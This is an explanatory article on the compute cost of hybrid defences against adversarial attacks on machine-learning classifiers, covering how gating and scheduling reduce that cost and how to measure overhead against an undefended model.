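# The compute cost of hybrid adversarial defences, and how scheduling reduces it

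## What hybrid defences are and what it means to schedule them

A hybrid defence combines two or more mechanisms to protect a machine-learning model against adversarial attacks. For example, it might pair a detector that screens inputs with a classifier trained to withstand attacks. The attacker alters an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gives a wrong answer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classes this as evasion and distinguishes it from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. Researchers first demonstrated evasion on image classifiers and security software, and later on models for speech, text and video.

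Every mechanism in a hybrid defence takes computing time. Defence scheduling means deciding which mechanism runs on which input, and in what order or when, instead of always running all of them. It is usually meant to save computing time without letting more attacks through.

### An adversarial input

The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which added a faint pattern to a picture of a panda. The pattern changed the label given by GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, from "panda" to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts. The size of the change corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

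The pattern came from the model itself. For each pixel value, Goodfellow and colleagues computed whether a small increase would raise or lower the model's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. They then moved every value by the same tiny amount in the direction that raised the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, J the loss and ε the size of the step. This attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes little compute because it needs only one backward pass through the network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger attack that takes many such steps and, after each one, pulls the result back inside the permitted distance from the original.

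According to Goodfellow and colleagues, such a small change can matter because its effects add up across inputs. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by εmn. This shift grows with the number of inputs, and an image has many, even though no single input moves by more than ε. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

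Attacks also work on physical objects. NIST describes one in which researchers defeated a road sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs.

### The four mechanisms

*AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark for automated attacks on published defences, names three common approaches: training the classifier on adversarial examples, detecting and rejecting such examples, and purifying the input. Hybr
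ids often add a fourth, the ensemble. For a compute budget, the main difference is whether the extra computation happens once, during training, or on every input at inference, when the finished model is in use.

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs altered to fool it, each paired with its correct label. In an early test on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, though only against the attack they had trained on. Almost all the extra computation happens during training, because the training program has to keep generating new attacks against the current version of the model. At inference the model runs as fast as before unless its designers have enlarged it, as Goodfellow and colleagues did, from 240 to 1,600 units per layer.

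Purification transforms an input to remove adversarial changes before the model classifies it. Typically, a generative model, one that can produce realistic images, rebuilds the image for the classifier. The classifier needs no retraining, which *DBLP* (2025), a paper on efficient purification, presents as the main advantage over adversarial training. Purification uses compute once to train the purifier, then again at inference for every input that goes through it.

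A detector is a separate test that estimates whether an input is adversarial. The system can then reject the input or process it further. The test can add little computation at inference, but NIST cites work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as building a defence against them.

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models by a plain or weighted vote. An attack has to fool enough members to change the result. Ensembles add compute in both training and inference, because the defender must train every member and run every member that votes.

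### One input through a hybrid

*Improving Security-Sensitive Deep Learning Models through Adversarial Training and Hybrid Defense Mechanisms* (Wen, Danso and Danso, 2025) describes a system that uses all four. One of its test data sets consists of German traffic signs, so suppose a camera delivers a picture of a sign that an attacker has altered.

The detector comes first. It takes the classifier's logits, the raw scores for each class before the model turns them into probabilities, and measures how far they lie from the logits of clean images: the distance from the clean mean, divided by the clean standard deviation. If this anomaly score exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the picture. (The detector needs the logits, so some classifier has to run once before there is any verdict at all.)

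The flagged picture then goes to a purifier, for which Wen and colleagues name two options. An autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it, tends to lose the adversarial pattern in the process. Randomised smoothing adds random noise, which makes a finely tuned pattern less effective. Finally, several models classify the cleaned picture. The system multiplies each model's probabilities by a weight that reflects the model's reliability, adds up the results for each class and returns the class with the highest total.

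Other hybrids have fewer stages. *Residual-guided hybrid framework for adversarially robust deep learning-based network intrusion detection* (Saha, Pervaiz and colleagues, 2026) uses two to protect a model that sorts network traffic by type of attack. An autoencoder tries to reproduce each input, and the system rejects the input if the reproduction is worse than 99.5 per cent of those on the training data. The remaining inputs go to an adversarially trained classifier. The system has no purifier and no second check, so legitimate inputs that it wrongly rejects never reach the classifier.

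Mechanisms are usually combined because each misses attacks that another catches. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) conclude that defences tend to hold against particular types of attack and that none covers them all. In *DYNAMITE*, a study of intrusion detection, Chen, Gungor and colleagues (2025) tested nine defences against six attacks on two sets of network traffic. The best single defence was adversarial training on the first set and feature squeezing, which simplifies the input, on the second. On the first set, adversarial training's macro F1 score, a measure of accuracy that gives every class equal weight, was 82 per cent against the FGSM attack but 40 per cent against the DeepFool attack.

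Mechanisms can also make up for each other's side effects. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *DDAD* that discarding the inputs a detector flags loses useful information, especially where data are scarce, as with images of rare diseases. A denoiser (a purifier that removes the added pattern) discards no inputs, but on its own it cannot tell clean inputs from adversarial ones. It therefore processes both, which often lowers accuracy on the clean ones. If the detector runs first, the denoiser processes only the inputs it flags.

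This argument holds only if the defences have gaps in different places. Goodfellow and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the same adversarial example often fools classifiers with different architectures and different training data. An ensemble of three similar models may therefore use three times as much compute as one model and still misclassify the same examples.

### What scheduling means

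An always-on defence runs every layer on every input, while a scheduled defence runs some layers only some of the time. There are three main ways to do this.

The first is gating. A gate is a test that uses little compute and decides whether an input goes on to a defence that uses more. The escalation rate is the share of all inputs that the gate sends on. A cascade is a series of defences, each using more compute than the last, in which most inputs stop early. In the system of Zhang and colleagues, inputs that the detector passes as clean go straight to the classifier, and inputs that it flags go through the denoiser first. Their detector compares batches of inputs, which suits a server with steady traffic better than a device that processes one image at a time. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) had already put a detector based on the statistical regularities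 of natural images in front of an adaptive denoising filter, and credited the detector's few false alarms with preserving accuracy on clean images. Both designs gate the denoiser to protect accuracy, and any saving in compute is a by-product rather than a stated aim.

A second form is selection, in which the system picks one defence for each input from a set of candidates. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier that uses a sample's features to predict which of nine defences will handle it best, so only that one needs to run. Unlike a gate, which determines whether an input needs more protection, a selector applies a defence to every input and determines only which one.

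Rotation changes the active defence over time, regardless of the input. It is meant more for security than for saving compute, since an attacker who has tuned an attack to one defence may face a different one on the next attempt. *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (2021) applies a related idea to a single model, which adapts its own parameters during testing so that "the attack cannot hit the same defense twice". The model updates on every input, natural or adversarial, which adds computation. Rotating among several finished defences, however, would use less compute than running them all together, because fewer run at a time.

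A perturbation schedule varies the strength of the attacks used in adversarial training as training goes on. The perturbation is the alteration made to the training input, and its permitted size sets the strength of the attack. Wen and colleagues start with small perturbations and enlarge them in stages, so that the model learns to resist weak attacks before it is trained on strong ones. This may well shorten training, but it doesn't affect which defence runs on which input once the system is in use. Wen and colleagues also claim savings from "optimized defense scheduling" in the same paper, so a reader could easily mistake evidence for one kind of schedule for evidence for the other.

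### How to count successes and failures

Four rates describe how a gated defence performs, and a hypothetical example helps tell them apart. A system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 500 are adversarial. A detector screens them all, and a purifier cleans the inputs the detector flags before they are classified.

| | Clean inputs | Adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and purified | 285 | 450 |
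| Not flagged | 9,215 | 50 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 |
| Attacks that succeed | – | 85 |

The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the system flags, here 450 of 500, or 90 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it wrongly flags, here 285 of 9,500, or 3 per cent. In total, the system flags 735 of the 10,000 inputs, so the escalation rate is 7.35 per cent. Nearly two in five flagged inputs are clean, despite the seemingly low false positive rate, because clean inputs are much more common than adversarial ones.

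The attack success rate is the share of adversarial inputs that still get the result the attacker wants. In the example, the detector missed 40 of the successful attacks and flagged another 45 that survived purification, so the rate is 85 of 500, or 17 per cent. The detection rate alone doesn't determine this figure, because purification can fail on a flagged attack and the classifier can still correctly classify an attack the detector missed, as it did for ten here.

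Saha and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the classifier mislabels the altered input, even if the detector would have rejected it. Another paper might count only the attacks that get through the whole system. Both would call the result an attack success rate, but the second figure could be much lower for the same defence.

These rates also depend on the attacker. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, including its schedule. Against the system in the table, an adaptive attacker would look for an alteration that fools the classifier while keeping the anomaly score below the threshold. The 90 per cent detection rate might then fall sharply. NIST notes that the field has a history of defences that did well against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones, and it cites one study that circumvented 13 such defences with adaptive attacks. A detection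 rate measured only with standard attacks is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate.

Wen and colleagues, citing earlier work, write that many hybrids need two to five times the resources of a baseline model, and they report that their own scheduling removes 40 per cent of the overhead. If savings of that size are real and hold up against an adaptive attacker, a scheduled hybrid can run in places that lack the resources for an always-on defence. Judging the savings requires knowing what the baseline was and which resources were counted.

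## How to measure the overhead against an undefended model

The overhead ratio is the defended system's resource use divided by that of the undefended baseline, which is the same model on the same task and hardware without the defence. The hard part is measuring both under the same conditions and making sure each figure covers a single resource.

### Fixing the conditions

The baseline should be the model a team would deploy if it faced no attackers, with the usual speed optimisations switched on. If a defence needs a bigger model, the added size counts as part of the defence. According to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), networks need significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean inputs.

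Hardware can change the ratio as much as the defence does. *SVDefense* (2025) deals with gradient inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from the updates that devices send to a shared model. This threat differs from evasion, but the overhead is still training time on the device with the defence divided by training time without it. Defences that add random noise made training take two to three times as long on two small GPU boards, the Jetson Orin Nano and the Jetson TX2, but added very little time on a Raspberry Pi 4, which trains on its CPU.

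Without a defence, one pass through the CIFAR-10 image data takes 130.1 seconds on the Pi and 3.6 seconds on the Orin Nano. A ratio of 2x to 3x on the Orin Nano would mean 3.6 to 7.2 extra seconds. The same number of extra seconds on the Pi would give a ratio of only 1.03x to 1.06x, because its undefended pass takes so much longer. Reports of overhead should therefore give absolute times alongside every ratio.

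Changing the hardware between the two measurements can make an overhead look like a saving. *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Meyers, 2024) lists cloud prices of $2.55 an hour for Nvidia's V100 GPU and $0.81 for its L4. If the baseline runs on the V100 and the defended system takes twice as long on the L4, the defended run costs 0.64 times as much as the baseline.

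Batch size, the number of inputs the hardware processes together, should match the intended use. Larger batches usually let the hardware process more inputs per second, but each input may have to wait for the others. If a camera needs an answer for every frame, the batch size should be one.

The input mix matters most for scheduled defences, because the compute they use depends on the inputs they receive. Suppose again that a detector flags 90 per cent of adversarial inputs and 3 per cent of clean ones. Suppose also that the undefended model answers in 10 milliseconds, the classifier and detector together take 12, and purifying and reclassifying a flagged input takes another 200. The 95th percentile in the table is the time within which 95 per cent of inputs get an answer.

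| Adversarial share of inputs | Escalation rate | Mean latency | 95th-percentile latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 18 ms (1.8x) | 12 ms (1.2x) |
| 5% | 7.35% | 26.7 ms (2.7x) | 212 ms (21.2x) |
| 50% | 46.5% | 105 ms (10.5x) | 212 ms (21.2x) |

The defence is the same in every row. Here, a test set that is half adversarial gives a mean latency almost six times that of clean traffic, though such a set is convenient for measuring the detection rate. It makes sense to measure ordinary traffic and traffic under attack separately, since the first determines the running cost and the second determines the capacity the system needs. Some attackers also try to increase the computation required, using the energy-latency attacks that *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) surveys.

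### Timing the whole pipeline

Timing should start when the raw input arrives and stop when the system returns its answer, so that it includes feature extraction, transfers between processors and any repeat run of the classifier.

A narrower measurement would miss some of the overhead of two detectors in *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS* (Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues, 2025), a study of systems that look for anomalies in sensor data. One rounds the readings to 16 levels and compares the model's output on the rounded input with its output on the original. Rounding takes almost no time, but the comparison needs a second run of the model. The other smooths each reading over a three-second window centred on that reading. In live use, the window would not be complete until about a second and a half after the reading arrived, so the defence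 would add a long delay with hardly any computation.

A program usually hands work to the GPU and carries on before the GPU has finished, so the timer should stop only once that work is complete. The first few runs are often slow because of one-off loading and compilation, so they should be reported separately as start-up time.

### A ratio for each resource

A single ratio can't describe a defence because its layers use resources in different proportions. For example, suppose an ensemble has three members, each the same size as the baseline model, and that combining their votes takes no measurable time. The members can run at the same time on three GPUs or one after another on a single GPU that holds all three.

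| Resource | How to calculate the ratio | Three GPUs | One GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency per input | defended ÷ baseline | 1.0x | 3.0x |
| Throughput per GPU | baseline ÷ defended | 3.0x | 3.0x |
| Total model memory | defended ÷ baseline | 3.0x | 3.0x |
| GPU time per input | defended ÷ baseline | 3.0x | 3.0x |
| Training GPU-hours | defended ÷ baseline | 3.0x | 3.0x |

Throughput is the number of inputs processed per second. Its ratio is the undefended model's throughput divided by the defended model's, so a higher number means more overhead. In practice, the ensemble's latency on three GPUs would be slightly above 1.0x that of the undefended model, because the system has to wait for the slowest member. Reporting only latency could make the ensemble seem to add almost no overhead, even though it uses three times as many GPUs.

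Latency overhead needs at least two ratios, one for the mean and one for the tail (the slowest few per cent of inputs). In the gated example with 5 per cent adversarial inputs, these ratios are 2.7x and 21.2x. A service that must answer every input within 100 milliseconds would miss that limit on more than 7 per cent of inputs, even though its mean latency is under 27 milliseconds.

An overhead ratio can also fall below 1.0x. The defence in *SVDefense* compresses the updates that devices send, which cut communication time by 23.7 to 48.6 per cent on four tasks. The communication-time ratio was therefore between 0.51x and 0.76x, although compression added some computation on the device.

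Energy is power multiplied by time, so measuring it requires a duration as well as a figure in watts. The V100 is rated at 250 watts and the L4 at 72, but a GPU does not always draw its rated power. Meyers measured consumption with KEPLER, a program that tracks the energy use of separate jobs on a shared cluster. All the monitoring took 6 per cent of a $1,000 research budget, so cost is a poor reason to omit energy measurements.

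### Training and inference in separate columns

A table should report training and inference compute in separate columns, because their relative weight depends on how much the model is used. At least one published table mixes them.

Suppose training the baseline takes 100 GPU-hours and inference takes 1 GPU-hour per million inputs. Defence A costs 11x in training and 1x at inference, as adversarial training might. Defence B costs 1x in training and 4x at inference, as a ready-made purifier might. If N is the number of inputs in millions over the model's lifetime, the totals in GPU-hours are:

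Undefended: 100 + N

Defence A: 1,100 + N

Defence B: 100 + 4N

A and B cost the same when 1,000 = 3N, which is at about 333 million inputs.

| Lifetime inputs | Undefended | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 110 | 1,110 (10.1x) | 140 (1.3x) |
| About 333 million | 433 | 1,433 (3.3x) | 1,433 (3.3x) |
| 1 billion | 1,100 | 2,100 (1.9x) | 4,100 (3.7x) |

Averaging each defence's two ratios would give 6x for A and 2.5x for B, which would rank B first at any volume. For other figures, the break-even volume, in millions of inputs, is the extra compute A needs for training divided by the extra compute B needs for inference per million inputs.

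The comparison also depends on how often the team retrains. At a million inputs a day, B's total compute takes about eleven months to reach A's. If the team retrains from scratch every three months, A uses another 1,100 GPU-hours each time and handles only about 90 million inputs in between, so B's total never reaches A's. The calculation assumes that both defences protect equally well, and it leaves out latency. If B also takes four times as long to answer, a strict time limit may rule it out at any volume.

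### A cost study of industrial detectors

Few studies measure several resources for the same detector. Meskini and colleagues recorded processor use, execution time and energy for their two best detectors of adversarial inputs. These were CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, and a small neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units. The team fed inputs to the trained detectors one after another, under four attacks at ten strengths each. The inputs came from two data sets, one of electric-vehicle charging sessions with 6 features and one of readings from a simulated clean room with 11.

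Processor use stayed at around 2.5 to 3 per cent, execution time below 0.0001 seconds and energy use below 0.00004 kilowatt-hours, except that the neural network had occasional peaks in time and energy under TIM, an attack designed to carry over from one model to another. Meskini and colleagues don't give the height of the peaks, but their charts' scales run to 0.005 seconds and 0.001 kilowatt-hours, 50 and 25 times the stated limits. CatBoost was steadier and more accurate. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, was at least 0.93 on the charging data and 0.99 on the clean-room data. The better version of the network reached about 0.9 on the charging data and 0.66 on the clean-room data.

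These results make it plausible that a small detector for a few sensor readings needs very few computing resources. They don't give an overhead ratio, because Meskini and colleagues don't report the resources used by the undefended anomaly detector. The researchers also don't name the hardware or the energy meter, and they acknowledge that they didn't measure the overhead of retraining.

It is also unclear how much work the figures cover. An energy of 0.00004 kilowatt-hours is 144 joules, and a computer that used 144 joules in 0.0001 seconds would draw about 1.4 megawatts, so the two limits can't both be close to the actual energy and time for a single input. The energy figure may cover a whole batch, but anyone budgeting for such a detector would have to measure its energy use again.

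### Pricing robustness against training

A defence that costs more may still be worthwhile if it makes attacks sufficiently expensive. Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, try to put this on a common scale. They calculate the training cost as the hourly price of the hardware multiplied by the training time, and the attacker's cost in the same way. If both sides use similar hardware, the price cancels out and leaves a ratio of times:

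TRASH score = training time per sample ÷ expected time until an attack succeeds

Meyers and colleagues estimate the expected time with survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for predicting how long a patient will live or a part will last. If the score is above 1, improving the model takes more compute than finding an input that fools it, and they consider the model broken.

Meyers and colleagues applied the score to ResNet image classifiers with 18 to 152 layers, using one V100 GPU and six attacks. They compared an undefended control with four low-compute defences: noise in the training images, noise in the output, rejection of low-confidence answers, and feature squeezing. No defence consistently beat the control. Deeper networks withstood attack slightly longer, but Meyers and colleagues attribute this mainly to slower inference.

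That finding exposes a weakness in the score. An attack has to run the model, so a slower model takes longer to attack. A defence that doubled inference time could therefore improve the score without making the model any harder to fool. The score is more useful alongside the inference ratio than as a replacement for it. Meyers and colleagues also left adversarial training out of the comparison because of its long run time, although it is the defence whose training overhead is the greatest concern.

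It also matters whether time is measured per sample or for the whole job. The published version, reprinted in Meyers's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), says both that every ResNet configuration met the minimum requirement and that all of them failed it. The first statement probably refers to time per sample and the second to total time. With 50,000 training images and 100 attacked ones, a score of 0.01 per sample means that total training time is five times total attack time.

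Meyers later applied the method to three GPUs. The choice of GPU changed the survival time by only about 20 per cent in either direction, though the most expensive cost three times as much per hour as the cheapest. The L4 did best on both price and survival. (Meyers puts its saving over the V100 at 75 per cent, but the listed prices give 68 per cent.) This is a reasonable argument against buying faster hardware to improve robustness, but it doesn't show that the models were safe on any of the three GPUs, since the attack cut their accuracy to the level of random guessing.

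### Common errors and how to spot them

A slow undefended baseline makes a defence's overhead look small. The usual sign of this problem is a table that gives ratios without absolute times. With absolute times, the reader can compare the baseline with other measurements of the same model on the same hardware. A baseline several times slower than those measurements needs an explanation.

Researchers often extract a detector's input features once, save them, and then time only the detector. If the reported latency is shorter than one run of the network that produces the features, the timing excludes that network. This omission could easily occur with a detector like that of Wen and colleagues, which needs the classifier's logits.

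A mean time per input doesn't show how long the slowest inputs take. Neither does dividing the time for a batch by the number of inputs, which Meyers and colleagues did to reduce random variation in their timings. Their method suits a comparison of training costs, but it assigns every input in a batch the same time. For a gated defence, that removes the difference between inputs that stop at the gate and inputs that go on.

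The cost and accuracy reported for a defence sometimes come from different settings. In *SVDefense*'s comparison, a defence called CENSOR stayed close to the undefended model's accuracy because it was active only in the first few rounds of training. With CENSOR active throughout, accuracy fell by 8 to 18 per cent, depending on the task. Combining a low cost from one setting with strong protection from another would describe a system that nobody has tested.

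A reported saving may be relative to another defence, or to an oracle that always makes the best choice, instead of the undefended model. A percentage saving with no 1.0x row for the undefended model anywhere in the results is a sign of this. If an always-on defence uses 6x the compute of the undefended model, a schedule that halves the defence's compute still uses 3x.

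## Where the extra compute comes from

Most of a defence's extra compute comes from running the model more often, so the baseline pass is a convenient unit. At inference, a baseline pass is one forward pass of the undefended model on one input. In training, it also includes a backward pass, with the forward pass computing the loss and the backward pass computing the gradients. For a component that isn't a copy of the model, such as an autoencoder, the number of baseline passes is its compute divided by the model's. Baseline passes measure the amount of computation, not how long it takes, because several passes can run in parallel and hardware can be idle between them.

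### Adversarial training

Undefended training takes one baseline pass per batch. Adversarial training with PGD has to build an attack on the batch first. Each of the k attack steps runs the current model forward and backward once, which is one baseline pass. The program then trains the model on the finished images, which takes one more. The total is k + 1 passes per batch, or 11x for the common choice of ten steps. (The count is approximate. An attack step can skip the gradients for the weights, which saves some work, but shifting and clipping the pixels adds some.)

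Measured training times roughly match the pass counts. *Accelerating Adversarial Training on Under-Utilized GPU* (Zhan, Wang and Xiong, 2025) cites 45.22 hours for adversarial training of a Wide ResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 and 3.88 hours for ordinary training, so adversarial training took 11.7 times as long. TRADES, a variant whose loss covers both the clean and the altered version of each image, needs two passes for the update instead of one, so with ten attack steps it takes 12 times the compute of ordinary training.

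Adversarial training adds no compute at inference if the network stays the same size. *Fast Preemption* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) lists an added time of 0 seconds for two adversarially trained classifiers, one of them a WideResNet-94-16. The compute such a network needs grows roughly with its depth times the square of its width, so the 94-16 version needs about ten times as much as the widely used WideResNet-28-10. That increase is part of the overhead for a team that would otherwise have deployed the smaller network.

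### Free and single-step training

In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues proposed "free" adversarial training, which uses one backward pass to compute the gradients for both the weights and the pixels. It repeats each batch several times, and every pass both updates the model and strengthens the attack. It also divides the number of epochs by the number of repeats, so the total compute stays close to that of standard training.

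A year later, Wong and colleagues published Fast AT, which keeps the attack separate but cuts it to a single FGSM step from a random starting point. This takes two passes per batch. Its weakness is catastrophic overfitting, in which the model abruptly loses its resistance to multi-step attacks such as PGD partway through training, while still doing well on the single-step attacks it trains on. A developer who monitors only the training attack would not notice this loss.

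Some later fixes lost part of the saving. According to Zhan and colleagues, GradAlign avoids the collapse by adding a penalty to the loss, but it takes roughly three times as long as Fast AT, which would put it at about 6x. N-FGSM starts from stronger random noise and stays at about 2x. By the same count, a 2024 method called TDAT comes to about 3x. Zhan and colleagues object that single-step methods are either less robust than multi-step training or require a long search for the right settings.

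### Attacking fewer images and using idle GPUs

Another way to reduce compute is to attack only some of the images in each batch. Bullet Train picks out the images close to the model's decision boundary, typically 20 to 40 per cent of the batch, and trains on the rest largely as they are. With ten attack steps on 30 per cent of the images, the compute should fall from 11 passes to 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4, plus the compute needed to choose the images.

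Zhan and colleagues found that this reduction in passes often doesn't save time. Every call to the attack program has a fixed overhead for launching work on the GPU, allocating memory and synchronising. If the model is small and the GPU powerful, this overhead dominates, and attacking a third of a batch takes almost as long as attacking all of it. They measured how much data the GPUs could process in the overhead time. It was six batches of 128 images for a ResNet-18 on four RTX 6000 Ada GPUs, but only an eighth of a batch for a Wide ResNet-34-10 on a single RTX 4090, so that GPU had no idle capacity to use.

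Attack Rider, Zhan and colleagues' own method, generates attacks for several batches in one call. It then shuffles the results and updates the model one batch at a time, as before. Suppose an attack call takes as long as ten updates and covers five batches. Each batch then takes the time of 10/5 + 1 = 3 updates instead of 11, a speedup of 3.67. Compared with Bullet Train alone, the researchers measured speedups of 3.45 on CIFAR-10 and 3.77 on a tabular dataset, with comparable robustness. One limitation is that the attacks for later batches are slightly out of date by the time the model trains on them, because the model changes after every update.

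Attack Rider shortens training without removing any passes. It suits small models on large GPUs, for example when a company uses the cloud to train a model for mobile phones. Zhan and colleagues exclude large vision and language models, whose training already keeps the GPU busy.

### Ensembles

An ensemble of n equal models needs n passes at inference, n times the memory and, if the members train separately, n times the training compute. *ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) includes an early attempt to work out these requirements for a large ensemble of weak defences. Each weak defence transforms the input in one way, for instance by rotating or compressing it, and passes the result to a classifier trained on inputs transformed in the same way. Meng and colleagues built 72 of them for handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) and 22 for the CIFAR-100 image set.

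In theory, N weak defences need about N times the memory of the undefended model, but latency depends only on the slowest defence because they all run in parallel. The measurements, made on a Google Cloud machine, were of the time taken by the transformations. On CIFAR-100, the slowest transformation took less time than one run of the classifier. On MNIST it took longer, probably because the classifier is so small. Combining the outputs took about a tenth of the time of a classifier run.

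From these figures, the latency of the CIFAR-100 system should be at most about 2.1x, made up of less than one pass for the transformation, one for the classifier and a tenth of a pass for the vote. Achieving this latency requires enough hardware to run 22 networks at once. The total work is at least 22 passes and could approach 44 if every transformation were as slow as the slowest.

Meng and colleagues also tested a version that picks one weak defence at random for each input. This needs one transformation and one pass per input, but the system must still keep all 22 models in memory or load them on demand. Some ensembles need more compute for training because they train their members together so that they make different mistakes. Meng and colleagues cite training compute that grows with the cube of the number of members, so doubling the size of such an ensemble would multiply it by eight.

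### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing classifies n copies of an input, each with different random noise, and returns the most common class. This takes n forward passes but only one model in memory. The copies can run as a batch, so latency on a GPU with spare capacity may rise by much less than a factor of n. The classifier usually has to train on noisy images, which adds almost no work per batch but rules out using a ready-made model unchanged.

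Predicting the class takes far fewer copies than certifying it. A certificate is a guarantee that no alteration up to a certain size would change the answer. If the winning class has probability p under the noise, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the certified radius in the usual simplified form is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Nobody knows p exactly, so the program has to use a lower bound that it can defend statistically from the copies it has run. Even if all n copies agree, that bound is only α^(1/n), where α is the accepted risk of error. For α = 0.001:

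| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |

Running a thousand times as many passes increases the largest possible radius by a factor of only about 2.5. The compute required therefore rises from fairly little for small radii to an extremely large amount for large ones.

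The number of passes per input varies between papers. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) write in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that a tight bound usually requires 10,000 to 100,000 passes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 100 noisy copies of each input at first and 10,000 for the estimate. For text, *AdaptDel* (2025) uses 1,000 copies to predict and 4,000 to certify. It deletes parts of the text at random instead of adding noise, and deletes a larger share of long inputs. Because each copy is shorter than the original, it takes less compute than a full baseline pass.

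A reported speedup depends on whether it covers only the certificate or the label as well. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) start from a smoothed ImageNet classifier that uses 50 copies for the label and 1,950 for the certificate. They replace the certificate with a test that needs one pass, a 1,950-fold reduction. The label still takes 50 passes, so the whole procedure takes 51 instead of 2,000, a speedup of about 39 times.

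The faster test also gives a weaker guarantee. A standard certificate applies to each input separately, with a small risk of statistical error. The faster test guarantees only that, on average, no more than 5 per cent of future inputs will pass even though an attack has changed their label. It approved 56 per cent of images, against 70 per cent for full smoothing. When Zargarbashi and colleagues sent the rejected images on to the full certificate, the share approved rose to 72 per cent and the average number of passes rose to 829 per image. An image that fails the faster test still takes about 2,000 passes.

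Lin and colleagues replace most of the passes with a calculation. They run the network once, estimate how noise in the input would spread its logits, and draw their samples from the resulting distribution. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they report that this cut the compute needed to certify an image by nearly a factor of ten. On small boards, which can run few copies in parallel, the speedup reached a factor of 494. Lin and colleagues present the guarantee as intact, although the calculation treats the network as linear near the input. After a tenfold reduction, a certificate that took 10,000 to 100,000 passes would still need as much compute as roughly 1,000 to 10,000 passes.

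### Autoencoder purification

An autoencoder processes the input once and the classifier then runs on the result, so the total compute is 1 + a classifier passes, where a is the autoencoder's compute divided by the classifier's. The same autoencoder can have a = 0.5 with a large classifier and a = 5 with one that needs a tenth of the compute. Anyone protecting a compact model should therefore check a before calling an autoencoder lightweight.

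Randomness can multiply the compute a defence needs. *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that cuts an image into overlapping patches, represents each patch by its strongest features and drops many of those features at random. A small decoder turns the remaining features into an input the size of the original image, which goes to an ordinary classifier. To make full use of the randomness, Bakiskan and colleagues repeat the process E times and average the classifier's outputs. The classifier has to run again for every version, so the total is E × (1 + a) passes, or 15 passes with a = 0.5 and ten versions.

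### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model adds noise to the image to drown out the attack, then removes the noise in small steps. Every step runs a large network, so the total compute is the number of steps times the compute for one pass through that network, plus one pass through the classifier. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced DiffPure, reports that inference time grows linearly with the amount of noise. Purification needs only part of the process that generates an image from scratch. *LightPure* (2024) cites 7.5 to 15 per cent of the steps as enough, or 75 to 150 steps for a model with 1,000.

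Calculating an overhead ratio also requires the classifier's time, and few papers report both. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) gives times for DiffPure on one CIFAR-10 image at increasing noise levels: 0.006, 0.140, 3.056, 5.770 and 8.648 seconds. The first is probably the time for the classifier alone, in which case the other four give overhead ratios that rise with the noise level from 23x to about 1,440x.

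More recent timings cover ImageNet. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) reports times for four configurations on one H100 GPU. Wang and colleagues used an A100, and *DBLP* gives times for its own method and several rivals. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, a classifier that takes 10 milliseconds.

| Method | Timed by | Seconds per image | Overhead ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
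| DiffPure | Wang and colleagues | 1.2 | 121x |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Nguyen and colleagues | 4.13 | 414x |
| DiffPure | *DBLP* | about 53 | about 5,300x |
| Lee and Kim, 620 steps in 8 runs | Nguyen and colleagues | 46.98 | 4,699x |
| NADD, 29 steps | Nguyen and colleagues | 1.08 | 109x |
| OSCP | *DBLP* | about 0.8 | about 81x |
| DBLP | *DBLP* | about 0.2 | about 21x |

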